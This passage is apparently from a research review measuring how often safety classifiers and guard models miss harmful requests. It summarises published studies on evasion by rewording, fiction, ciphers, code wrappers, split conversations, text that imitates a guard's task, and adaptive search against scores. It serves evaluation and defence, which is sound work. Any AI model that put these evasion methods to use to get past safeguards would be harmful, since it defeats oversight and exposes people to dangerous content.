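Some of the new prompts that Young labelled as harmful also look innocent. In one, a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. In another, someone who wants to test a company's defences against tampering asks how it detects gradual damage to machinery. A third asks how an organisation would detect and counter a disinformation campaign. The near-perfect agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts shows only that they applied the same standard. A guard trained to recognise violence, weapons and hate speech can't be expected to flag a refund request, and a shop that wants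 to stop customers from talking it into breaking its returns policy needs a different tool. The published examples don't show how many of the 135 prompts look innocent. Even if a quarter of the 135 were harmless and Qwen3Guard passed all of those, its miss rate on the rest would be at least 51%.

A classifier's miss rate can rise simply because the prompts are unfamiliar. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an older IBM benchmark, Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared 15 defences on two groups of datasets. They trained several small classifiers on material from the first group and kept the second group to test them on unfamiliar prompts. These classifiers did worse on the second group. For example, the miss rate rose from 4% to 9% for DeBERTa, a small language model, and from 38% to 60% for a much simpler classifier that looks only at individual words.

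The division between the groups had no such meaning for other companies' guards, but some of their miss rates also differed widely between the two. Llama Guard 2 missed 27% of attacks in the first group and 50% in the second, while a Protect AI detector missed 78% in the first and 45% in the second. Granite Guardian 3.0 missed between 6% and 8% in both. (Granite Guardian's false-alarm rate on the second group works out at about 5%, compared with 2% for Llama Guard 2.) A large difference in miss rates between two sets of prompts is therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless the sets are otherwise alike.

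*GuardNet* (2026) reports a larger drop for the same Protect AI detector. On a test that overlapped with public data, the detector had a perfect F1 score, a measure that combines misses and false alarms. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, its F1 was zero, meaning it caught none of the harmful ones. *GuardNet* presents this as evidence of memorisation. But Protect AI built the detector to find prompt injections, and the JailbreakBench prompts are mostly direct requests, which such a detector can miss even when it works as intended.

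Changes of format can also alter a guard's verdict. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and add them to the conversation before the model answers. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle* (2025), adding documents changed 10.9% of guards' verdicts on requests and 8.4% of their verdicts on answers, even though no one was trying to deceive the guards. Most of the changes were for the worse. Young instead varied the instructions that accompany each prompt. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 49% to 69% depending on the instructions, but Qwen3Guard's stayed within one point, so sensitivity to format is not a good explanation for its fall.

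Contamination could still explain Qwen3Guard's low miss rate on public prompts. To distinguish it from other explanations, a researcher would need new prompts that differ from the old ones only in their exact wording.

### The same attack in different words

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) reports a small experiment from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It tested 13 guard models and two versions of the general-purpose model Mistral on 100 blatantly unsafe requests and 100 safe ones, and covered only the check on the user's prompt. One of the attacks was DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested fictional scenes.

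IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of requests using this attack, even when the attacker could pick the most successful of five scenes for each request. Bassani and Sanchez then rewrote the attack's template, keeping its logic but changing its words, and the four models missed between 29% and 98%. The models had also flagged many *safe* requests placed inside the original template, and three of the four flagged at least 92% of them in every scene. The models seem to have been reacting to the template itself, and Bassani and Sanchez conclude that the models' training may have included it or something similar.

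The new template was probably a stronger attack in its own right, which complicates the comparison. Llama Guard 3 8B had shown little sign of prior exposure to the original template, yet its miss rate rose from 15% with the original to 68% with the new one. Some of the increase for Granite Guardian presumably has the same cause. Still, its near-perfect detection and near-constant false alarms with the original are hard to explain without some prior exposure to that wording. That combination is better evidence of exposure than a gap between two unrelated sets of prompts.

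In the study's other results, a guard's weak points varied with the type of disguise. Llama Guard 3 8B accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads on Hugging Face when Bassani and Sanchez counted them in February 2025.

| Form of the unsafe request | Missed by Llama Guard 3 8B | Missed by Granite Guardian 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 1% |
| Misspelled keywords, best of five kinds | 20% | 5% |
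| Euphemisms and indirect wording | 32% | 6% |
| Jailbreak templates, average of 84 | 10% | 0% |
| Jailbreak templates, best of 84 | 100% | 1% |
| Programming task, best of eight versions | 87% | 100% |

Llama Guard's two figures for jailbreak templates describe the same data. Bassani and Sanchez inserted each of 100 unsafe requests into each of 84 templates collected from online forums and other sources. A miss rate of 10% means that, on average, about eight of the 84 templates worked for any given request. A template picked at random will therefore usually fail, but every request in the study got through with at least one template. The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B had an average miss rate of 5%, and every request got past it too. An attacker can do this by working through a public list, without inventing anything or studying the classifier.

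Granite Guardian 3.1 8B resisted the templates far better, but it flagged 45% of safe requests placed inside one, compared with 8% for Llama Guard 3 8B. MD-Judge, an academic guard model, missed none of the unsafe requests in templates but flagged 89% of the safe ones. An operator might accept these false alarms, since people rarely put ordinary questions inside a jailbreak template. But they mean that these guards were often detecting the template rather than the request, so their low miss rates may not carry over to unfamiliar templates.

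Misspellings differ from other jailbreaks because ordinary users make them all the time. When Bassani and Sanchez put a typing error in each keyword, Granite Guardian 3.1 8B flagged between 10% and 27% of safe requests, depending on the kind of error. Llama Guard 3 8B never flagged more than 2%. Its higher miss rate on misspelled unsafe requests is partly a tradeoff for flagging so few safe ones.

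Attacks that disguised a request as a programming task got past nearly every guard. Simple ciphers did too, although with some guards this was only because the attacker could choose the cipher. Bassani and Sanchez tested only the guards, but for an attack to succeed, the main model must also decode the request and agree to answer it. In Xin and colleagues' experiment on Mistral-7B, the programming disguise got past Llama Guard's input check in 57% of attempts, but the pass rate fell to 20% after the output check.

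The study's best-known figure is the 44.5% average success rate of an attack that adds a single token to a prompt. Bassani and Sanchez searched for the token separately for each guard, so that figure doesn't belong with the static results.

### Harmful requests without a disguise

An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the guard misses the plain request. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 1% of Bassani and Sanchez's undisguised requests, but their test suite deliberately contains only clear-cut dangers. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead drew over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including companies' codes of conduct, financial regulators' guidance and the EU's AI Act. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, along with harmless examples on the same topics.

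On this material, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 30% of violations in cybersecurity, 51% in finance, 81% in education and more than 92% in code generation, though none of them were disguised. IBM's Granite Guardian 3B missed fewer in all four areas (10%, 14%, 16% and 45%), while Microsoft's Azure Content Safety missed at least 86% in every area. Much of this reflects a difference in rules. Llama Guard checks text against Meta's list of dangers, which was not written to catch insecure code or unfair hiring, and a company that needs those rules enforced would have to supply or train a guard for them. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of how well these products do what their makers intended, but a better guide for a bank or school planning to install one unchanged.

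Later versions of Llama Guard detected more kinds of prohibited content. The average F1 score on rules taken from Instagram's policies rose from 0.29 for the first version to 0.61 for the fourth. Most of the improvement came in areas such as misinformation, where the first version had caught almost nothing. The fourth version scored slightly below the third on hate speech.

Kang and colleagues then added adversarial text to some of the examples. They started from a few known tricks, such as giving the guard an unrelated reasoning task, and used an automated search to refine the wording. They tested only examples that five leading guards had all caught without the added text, and counted how many each guard missed with it.

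| Guard model | Share of previously caught examples now missed |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 20% |
| LLM Guard (using GPT-4o) | 65% |
| Aegis Defensive | 68% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 78% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 93% |

The result for Granite Guardian contrasts sharply with the Joint Research Centre's study, where other Granite Guardian models missed almost nothing inside familiar templates. The models differ in version and size, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they fit the suspicion that the earlier result depended on the templates being familiar. WildGuard was much more robust than the other guards. The guards were also more robust on more serious violations. On practices that the AI Act bans outright, WildGuard missed almost nothing even after the attack.

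Most of the guards in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), one of the most recent comparisons, compares a new guard with its competitors on the same tests, 15 models in all. The new guard's developers ran the comparison and have an interest in the outcome, so the figures for their rivals deserve some caution. One of the tests was S-Eval, a benchmark with separate sets of plain harmful prompts and attack prompts.

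| Guard model | Plain harmful prompts missed | Attack prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | 33% | 40% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% | 41% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64% | 55% |

All four guards missed at least a third of the plain prompts and at least a third of the attacks. The lowest miss rate was Nemotron's on plain prompts. Llama Guard 4, the newest and largest of Meta's three models here, missed more plain prompts than the other guards and only slightly fewer attacks than Llama Guard 3 8B. Larger models weren't reliably better in the other studies either. The 1B version of Llama Guard 3 beat the 8B version in Young's test and, on average, in Kang and colleagues' test, but it also raised far more false alarms in Young's.

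Surprisingly, attacks made little difference on S-Eval, and two of the guards missed fewer attack prompts than plain ones. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest a likely reason. Disguising a harmful request can make a guard miss a request it would otherwise have caught, but it can also make the guard flag one it would otherwise have let through. These effects may nearly cancel out in the overall miss rate. Kang and colleagues could measure only the first effect because they started with examples that every guard had caught. Their 93% success rate is therefore compatible with the almost unchanged miss rate on S-Eval.

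## What makes a disguised request hard for a classifier to recognise?

A disguise has to stop the classifier from recognising a request while leaving the main model able to understand it. Attackers therefore look for differences between the two systems. The main model may be able to decode a cipher or read a language that the classifier can't, or it may receive a whole conversation when the classifier receives only one message.

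### Rewording and fiction

A novelist and a poisoner can ask the same question in the same words, and the text may give no sign of their different purposes. An operator who wants to serve novelists has to let most crime fiction through, and an attacker can present a harmful request as crime fiction.

Bassani and Sanchez rewrote their 100 unsafe requests with euphemisms and hints. IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed 3% to 9% of them, and the other eleven models missed 21% to 51%. Bassani and Sanchez rewrote the requests by hand because automatic methods often changed what a request meant, which is also a problem for developers who want thousands of such examples for training.

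Fictional framing had an equally uneven effect. The first Llama Guard missed 14% of the plain requests, but it missed between 36% and 80% of the same requests when they were placed in a story, depending on which of five settings the story used.

Rewording a text can change a guard model's verdict even when the rewording isn't meant to evade detection. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often six guard models reversed a confident verdict. Fewer than 1% of confidently safe verdicts changed to unsafe, but between 36% and 75% of confidently unsafe ones changed to safe, depending on the guard. Several of the unsafe-to-safe rates are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests that few texts were initially judged confidently unsafe, and some reversals may have corrected a mistake. Still, all six guards showed the same imbalance, which favours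 an attacker who tries another wording.

Disguised requests are hard to recognise partly because of how guards learn. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) explains the problem in a closely related case, models fine-tuned to resist prompt injections. The training labels mark each prompt as benign or malicious but give no reason. The model can therefore learn any feature that predicts the label, and a recurring phrase is easier to learn than an intention. Training can correct this mistake only if the data also contain harmless prompts with the same phrase.

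*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a shortcut in guards that check answers. In WildGuardMix, a public training set, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful prompts were refusals, and every refusal was labelled harmless. A guard trained on this set could learn that any answer containing a refusal is safe, whatever else it contains. The researchers tested this by adding a short refusal to harmful answers and leaving the rest unchanged. WildGuard, which was trained on that set, caught 67% of 282 harmful answers before the change. Only 30% were still caught with each of three different refusals at the start, while adding neutral sentences made almost no difference.

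The refusals barely affected two guards trained on a more varied collection of safe answers. Smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family. Suppressing a small number of a guard's internal components reduced the problem without full retraining. Across seven guards, this cut the average share of harmful answers that an opening refusal could hide from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals.

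### Encoded requests

Large models learn many ciphers and programming languages from their training data, so they can often decode requests written in them. Guard models are usually smaller, and their safety training consists mostly of ordinary text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts, each put into 19 encodings. Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the prompts in any genuine cipher. The general-purpose models underlying the two guards could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 encodings at all.

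Some guards block far more encoded prompts without necessarily being able to read them. Bassani and Sanchez encoded both safe and unsafe requests, which makes it possible to check whether a guard can still tell them apart. The results for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B show why this check is needed.

| Form of the request | Unsafe requests flagged | Safe requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 1% |
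| Letters swapped for similar-looking symbols | 100% | 92% |
| Cipher A | 79% | 74% |
| Cipher B | 100% | 100% |
| Cipher C | 0% | 0% |

The guard separates the two kinds of request almost perfectly when they are in plain text. When they are in the ciphers, it classifies both nearly the same way, so it must be reacting to the format.

A guard could also recognise the harmful content in a request and pass it anyway. The difference matters to developers because more training on verdicts could help only a guard that already recognises the content. To test for this recognition, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on the guards' activations to tell harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it to the encoded versions.

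After stricter checks, the researchers found clear evidence that the guards recognised harmful content without blocking it for only one encoding, a light one that leaves the visible text unchanged. This affected about 8 prompts in 100 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. Before those checks, the probe had seemed to show that Llama Guard recognised 77% of the harmful prompts in one cipher and blocked none. But Llama Guard's underlying model couldn't decode that cipher, and the researchers concluded that the probe had picked up surface features. The method couldn't establish whether the guards understood anything written in true ciphers. The most likely explanation is that they can't read them, but this remains unproven.

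Putting a harmful request inside a programming task also makes it harder to recognise. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain language but 43.4% of the same requests inside a programming task. Of the five guards, only Llama Guard 3 held steady, blocking 94% either way, but the programming format raised its false-alarm rate on harmless requests from 10% to 61%.

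The remedy proposed there is to have the main model restate the request in plain language, without answering it, and to run the guard on the restatement. This lets the guard use the larger model's ability to interpret the request, but it adds a model call to every request and depends on the main model restating the request faithfully. Checking the output gives another chance to catch the attack, because an encoded question can still produce an answer in plain language, unless the attacker gets the model to encode the answer too.

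Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no amount of training will let a much faster filter catch every disguised request. In their proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic puzzle that is quick to make but takes a long series of calculations to solve. The attacker then hides the puzzle in the random choices that go into writing an innocent-looking prompt. A model with enough computing time can solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

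The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which is a common but unproven assumption in cryptography. It also relies on a specially constructed model, whose behaviour Ball and colleagues concede may be contrived. The theorem therefore rules out a prompt filter that uses little compute and is guaranteed to catch every disguise on every possible model, but it gives no estimate of how often real filters fail. It also covers only filters without access to the model's internals, so it does not apply to probes, which can use the results of the main model's own computation.

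### Requests in pieces

An attacker can also divide a request into parts that are harmless on their own, within one prompt or over several messages. The main model puts the parts together, but a classifier that scores each message separately never receives the full request. Long prompts can create the same problem for detectors that have to scan them in segments, such as Meta's.

Wang and colleagues compared how often several guards missed different kinds of attack when the guards checked only the user's input. The results also cover harmful requests in Bengali.

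| Guard | Jailbreaks shared online | Request split within a prompt | Request spread over a conversation | Request in Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (original) | 56% | 84% | 97% | 95% |
| WildGuard | 3% | 50% | 76% | 80% |
| GuardReasoner | 1% | 36% | 74% | 35% |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner, which generates reasoning before it classifies a request, caught nearly all the jailbreaks that people had shared online. But they missed about three quarters of the requests spread over a conversation. The columns are based on 1,000, 100, 600 and 315 prompts respectively, so the figures for split prompts are the least precise.

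Many of the missed requests did no harm, because the main model, Llama-3-8B, often failed to give a harmful answer. Without a guard, attacks that were spread over a conversation succeeded 23% of the time. When a guard checked the answers, the rate fell only to 22% with the original Llama Guard, but to 15% with WildGuard and 11% with GuardReasoner. A more flexible attack, which plans a conversation and revises the plan along the way, succeeded in 91 of 100 cases without a guard and in 95 or 96 with any of these three checking the answers.

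Wang and colleagues take this as a failure of guards that consider the whole session, by which they mean guards that read the user's input together with the model's answer. That is a narrower task than judging a long conversation as a whole. A classifier designed for the broader task might do better, though it would have to process more text each time it checked a reply.

### Unfamiliar languages and formats

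A general-purpose model learns languages from a huge amount of ordinary text, but a guard also needs examples labelled as harmful or harmless, which are scarcer outside English. The weakness varies a great deal between guards. In Wang and colleagues' test, the original Llama Guard missed 95% of the Bengali requests, while GuardReasoner missed 35%.

The misses had little effect in that experiment because Llama-3-8B gave a harmful answer to only about 4% of the Bengali requests even without a guard. A model more fluent in Bengali might have understood and answered more of them, leaving more for the guard to catch. The test covers one language and older guards, and newer ones such as Qwen3Guard support more languages.

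Unusual typography can matter as much as an unfamiliar language. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ordinary letters with wider versions of the same letters, Llama Guard 3 8B blocked 85 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked none. A person could easily read the altered prompts. Developers can add unusual formats to the training data, but they need to include harmless examples in each format too. Otherwise the classifier may learn to flag the format itself, as Granite Guardian seems to have done with swapped letters.

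### Text that misleads a guard about its task

The weakness behind prompt injection also affects guard models. An attacker can add text that imitates the layout of the guard's own task. The guard then judges a harmless passage the attacker supplied and approves it, so the software forwards the harmful request. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) measured how often this works and tried to prevent it.

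The first experiment used Shieldstral, a guard with three billion parameters from the French company Mistral AI. Kanwat took 75 harmful requests that Shieldstral normally flagged, and the imitation got all 75 past it. A plain instruction to disregard the request got none past, so instruction-following alone does not explain the result. In a follow-up with 39 requests, Kanwat made the attacker's passage harmful as well, and Shieldstral flagged all 39, which showed that its verdict depended on the attacker's passage.

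Kanwat then tried 52 variants on five guards. For every guard, at least one variant got through on 93% or more of the requests the guard had flagged without an attack (between 113 and 536 requests, depending on the guard). Choosing the best variant after seeing the results makes the attack look more effective than it is. Imitation also explains some guards' failures better than others'. On the 1B version of Llama Guard 3, harmless text that imitated nothing got 41% of requests past, so part of that guard's weakness is unrelated to imitation.

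To repair Shieldstral, Kanwat retrained it to score a whole text at least as high as the original guard scored the text's most harmful part. The main test used 297 harmful requests that the original guard flagged, or 292 for each of two retrained versions. On newly worded attacks from the families used in training, the bypass rate fell from 69.4% to between 0.7% and 1.4%. The repair also carried over to families that Kanwat had kept out of training, where the rate fell from 75.0% to between 0.8% and 1.6%.

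Retraining did little to help Shieldstral detect harmful texts when there was no attack. It missed more than half of those in a general sample both before and after retraining, and the bypass rates exclude those misses. When Kanwat retrained the small Llama Guard 3 in the same way, the bypass rate on new attack families fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the retrained guard also flagged 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation of an attack, up from 2.4%.

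Retraining also failed to stop an attacker who could see the guard's scores. With up to 300 queries per request, an automated search got 47 of 50 requests past one of the retrained versions. Most of the successful attempts used an arrangement that was rare in training and absent from the tests behind the 1% figures. For 26 of the 47 requests, the search could also succeed using harmless text that didn't imitate anything.

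Fifty requests is a small sample, and the main experiments covered short English texts. Kanwat also tested the guards without a main model behind them.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that fools the classifier may also make the model's answer worse, because a model that has to decode a cipher or keep up a role may make more mistakes. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. Earlier studies measured losses ranging from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack.

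In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy five of Anthropic's Claude models lost under 28 jailbreaks. They used harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology and science benchmarks, so they could compare each model's accuracy with and without each jailbreak. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, as a determined attacker would.

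Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum thinking effort. These losses are relative, so a model that normally answers 60% of questions correctly falls to 40% if it loses a third of its accuracy. In percentage points, Haiku lost an average of 20.4 and Opus lost 7.1. The gap is narrower in points because Opus starts from a higher score, but it is still large.

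Jailbreaks reduce the accuracy of stronger models less, mainly because those models are better at decoding. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a model must decode before it can answer the question. Zhu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and decoding success in transcripts from three of the models. Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks without a cipher, such as those based on role-play, generally reduced accuracy by less than 10% in the models stronger than Haiku.

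Decoding a question doesn't fully restore a model's performance. The average loss across all models was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues suggest that handling the disguise competes with working through the problem, and that small errors then build up from step to step. They didn't test this explanation, and five benchmarks are too few to settle it.

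The argument that a disguised request yields a useless answer is therefore weakest for the most capable models. On all five benchmarks, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on average under a jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5 did without one. Its decoding ability helps the attacker both by letting the model read requests that a smaller classifier can't and by preserving the quality of the answer. Some attacks cause almost no loss in quality, including an automated one that can evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making answers meaningfully worse when arguing that a model is safe to release.

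This evidence is limited to one company's models, though, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't get past that company's current classifiers. Picking the right option on a test is also easier than writing a complete laboratory procedure. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked on a biology task as an agent, taking a series of actions instead of answering one question. A selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%, so a disguise may still make the model much less useful to an attacker who needs it to carry out a long piece of work.

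## How far does the rate rise when the attacker adapts to the classifier?

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far without adapting them to the classifier. An attacker who revises each blocked attempt and retries it against the same classifier can get past it more often. The size of the increase depends partly on what the attacker can learn about the classifier.

### What the attacker can see

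*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With the most access, the attacker has the classifier's parameters and can calculate which changes to a text would lower its score. Anyone can get this access to an open guard model such as Llama Guard by downloading it. An attacker with less access can submit texts and see their scores. If one version scores 0.95 and the next scores 0.80, the change helped, even if the classifier blocked both. With the least access, the attacker learns only whether the classifier blocked a text. A near miss then looks the same as a hopeless attempt, so an automated search becomes much like random guessing.

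Attackers who can't see a classifier's scores can partly compensate by asking another language model to judge how close an attempt came, or by practising on a classifier they do have access to. They may also know how the defence works. Nasr and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps against MELON, a defence against prompt injection. MELON runs the main model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model repeats any of its actions. An automated attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew its full design. MELON isn't a safety classifier, but few other studies isolate the effect of knowing a defence's design.

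### One attack, with and without the filter in view

Xin and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of two versions of TAP, one of the rewriting attacks from their main experiment, against OpenAI's moderation filter. Mistral-7B was the target, and GPT-4 scored each answer. The standard version stops once an answer gets the top score, even if the filter would block it. The adaptive version stops only when an answer gets the top score and also passes the filter.

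| Version of the attack | Success rate | Average rounds, all requests | Average rounds, successful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no filter in place | 97.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Standard, filter in place | 28.4% | 2.03 | 1.83 |
| Adaptive, filter in place | 88.3% | 3.42 | 2.52 |

The filter lowered the success rate by 69 percentage points when the attack took no account of it, and by 9 points when the attack adapted to it. Adapting therefore reversed 87% of the drop. The change to the attack was small. The standard version did badly largely because it stopped at the first answer GPT-4 accepted, when further rewriting would often have produced one that also passed the filter. The adaptive version, as Xin and colleagues describe it, needed only the filter's verdict, not its scores.

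Over all requests, the adaptive version took 68% more rounds, which Xin and colleagues round up to "nearly doubling". The average for successful requests is a better guide to the price of a success, and it rose by 38%, or about 0.7 of a round. (A round can involve several versions of the prompt, so the number of queries is higher than the number of rounds.)

The remaining gap of 9 points comes from requests where the attack reached its limit before finding a version that passed both GPT-4's check and the filter. Xin and colleagues take the gap as evidence that filters make jailbreaking harder even for attackers who try to evade them. That is true, but the added difficulty was modest here, and a longer search might have closed some of the gap. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one attack, one small target model and one filter. That filter missed 23% of harmful prompts even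 without a jailbreak, so a better one might have left a wider gap.

### Injection detectors under a heavy search

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave their attackers far more resources. Four of the twelve defences they attacked were detectors that scan text: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor and PIGuard.

The tests of these detectors used prompt injections, not jailbreaks. They ran on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office and travel tasks for a user and an attacker plants text in material the model retrieves. An attack succeeds if the model does what the attacker wanted. The attacker used a language model to propose new versions of the planted text, and that model received the detector's verdicts and confidence scores after each batch. This search succeeded more than 90% of the time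 against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

The researchers gave the attacker a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could defeat it in a day. The rates therefore don't show how many attempts an attacker with less computing power would need.

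It is also uncertain how well the results carry over to classifiers that look for harmful content. Many of the successful injections looked like routine workplace messages, and the detectors could not have flagged them without also flagging many harmless texts. A request for help with a nerve agent is harder to disguise as routine, because the main model still has to be able to tell what it is about. Nasr and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, with success rates of 96% to 100%, but against defences built into the model's instructions or training rather than separate classifiers.

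The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Its 40 challenges covered ten models and five defences. Participants could watch the model's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them whether a defence was in place. Together they beat every challenge, and they produced 123 successful injections against the detectors even under the strictest setting. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively 100%.

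The 100% is a collective rate, since a scenario counted as broken if any one participant got through once. There was a way past every defence, but a typical participant may not have been able to find it. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful text, which encouraged people to keep submitting after their first success, so some of the 123 injections may be trimmed versions of others.

### When evasion spoils the attack

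Changing a prompt to get past a detector can also make it a worse jailbreak. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found this in *GuardrailAgent* when they tested their own defence, which checks requests in stages. It first compares each prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and flags close matches. A language model then compares the remaining prompts with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaking. If a prompt passes both checks, another stage examines the main model's answer.

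The researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping early if a prompt no longer closely resembled the stored ones. Of the 1,440 prompts, 232 got past the similarity check, but the next stage caught 184 of those.

| | Got past both input checks | Drew a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 6.9% | 4.9% |
| Reworded prompts | 3.3% | 1.4% |

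Chang and colleagues suggest that the rewording removed some of what made the jailbreaks effective, and the figures support this. Of the original prompts that got past the input checks, about 71% drew a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. But this doesn't explain why the input checks also caught more of the reworded prompts than of the originals.

An attacker who rewords a prompt only to evade the classifier can easily make it less effective against the main model. Rewording a role-play prompt, for instance, can remove phrases that classifiers recognise but that also help get the main model to answer. The adaptive attack on OpenAI's filter avoided this problem by accepting a prompt only if the answer was harmful and passed the filter.

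The fall from 4.9% to 1.4% is weak evidence that the defence would hold up against a determined attacker. The rewording stopped as soon as a prompt passed the similarity check, whether or not the next stage would catch it. A real attacker could also try both the original and reworded versions of each prompt, and would then succeed at least 4.9% of the time, and up to 6.3% if the two versions worked on entirely different requests.

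In another test, Chang and colleagues tried to confuse the defence by adding five standard types of injected instruction to the prompts. The input checks caught between 86% and 93% of prompts with these additions, compared with 93% without them. But the additions were fixed in advance, so the test was adaptive only in that it targeted the defence.

### An attacker with full access

If evading a classifier can spoil an attack, developers might build a defence that makes this happen as often as possible. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, propose a classifier called LADE that works roughly this way. It uses the main model's own output probabilities instead of a separate guard model. When a request arrives, the main model calculates a probability for every token that could begin its answer. LADE checks 500 of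 these tokens, chosen because their probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless requests. It blocks the request if their pattern is close enough to those produced by known harmful requests.

Lee and colleagues then attacked LADE and four guard models with full knowledge of how each one worked. For each of 50 harmful prompts, they ran an automated search for extra text that would make Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin a harmful answer and also evade the classifier. They limited the search to 200 steps of 128 candidates each, or 25,600 candidates per prompt, for every classifier.

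| Classifier | Caught when the search ignored the classifier | Caught when the search targeted it |
|---|---|---|
| LADE | 100% | 48% |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 61.3% | 0% |

(The figures in the middle column probably come from a larger set of prompts, since 99.7% isn't possible with 50, but the falls are far too large for this to matter.)

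The results measure detection only, so the attack success rates could be lower than the miss rates of 52% to 100%.

Lee and colleagues attribute LADE's advantage to taking its signal from the main model. To evade LADE, the attacker has to change how that model begins its answer and still get it to give a harmful one. With a separate guard, the attacker can work on evading the guard and getting a harmful answer more independently. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because WildGuard is also a separate model and caught far more than either version of Llama Guard. The researchers also designed both LADE and the attack on it, and a different search might evade it more often.

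The researchers later ran a stronger adaptive search against both the original LADE and an updated version, in which they had added examples of successful evasion to the patterns it treats as harmful. The update had raised detection of one known attack from 42% to 93.5%, and false alarms from 2.2% to 5.4%. Against the stronger search, the updated version caught 48% of prompts and the original caught 24%, half its score in the first adaptive test. The update helped, but its 93.5% detection rate on the unchanged attack was a poor guide to how it would do against a new one.

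### A related case from platform moderation

People who post on social media also reword what a moderator blocks. Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EvoHarmBench*, using 5,002 Chinese texts from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The platforms' moderation had missed every text until users reported it. The texts included pornography, abuse, spam, gambling promotions and advertisements meant to draw customers away from the platform.

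In one study, seven leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as moderators and missed an average of 38.4% of the original harmful texts. A language model then reworded the texts over 12 rounds, using each moderator's verdicts and stated reasons. By the end, an average of 80.3% of the reworded texts passed moderation and, according to an automated grader, kept a recognisable harmful meaning. The rate ranged from 73.0% to 88.8% across moderators. Most of the increase came in the early rounds.

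Jian and colleagues call their measure a conservative lower bound because the grader often missed harmful meaning that people could see. But it also made the opposite mistake. When people checked a sample of texts that had passed moderation, they found no harmful meaning in 16% of those the grader had counted as successes, and they found it in 77% of those the grader had rejected. If those proportions hold for the full results, the true average is far above 38.4%. It is between 67% and 82%, depending on how many of the remaining texts passed moderation.

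Moderation is in some ways an easier target than a chatbot, because the post only has to make sense to a human reader, with no main model to misread it or refuse. The moderators in this test also explained their decisions, which a platform doesn't have to do. The study didn't measure false alarms, so it can't show whether a stricter moderator would have been practical.

Training on ordinary examples gave little protection against reworded attacks. Jian and colleagues trained three smaller models on 5,000 labelled texts from a real platform. After 12 rounds of rewording, the attack success rate was 3 percentage points lower against one trained model than against its untrained version, and slightly higher against the other two.

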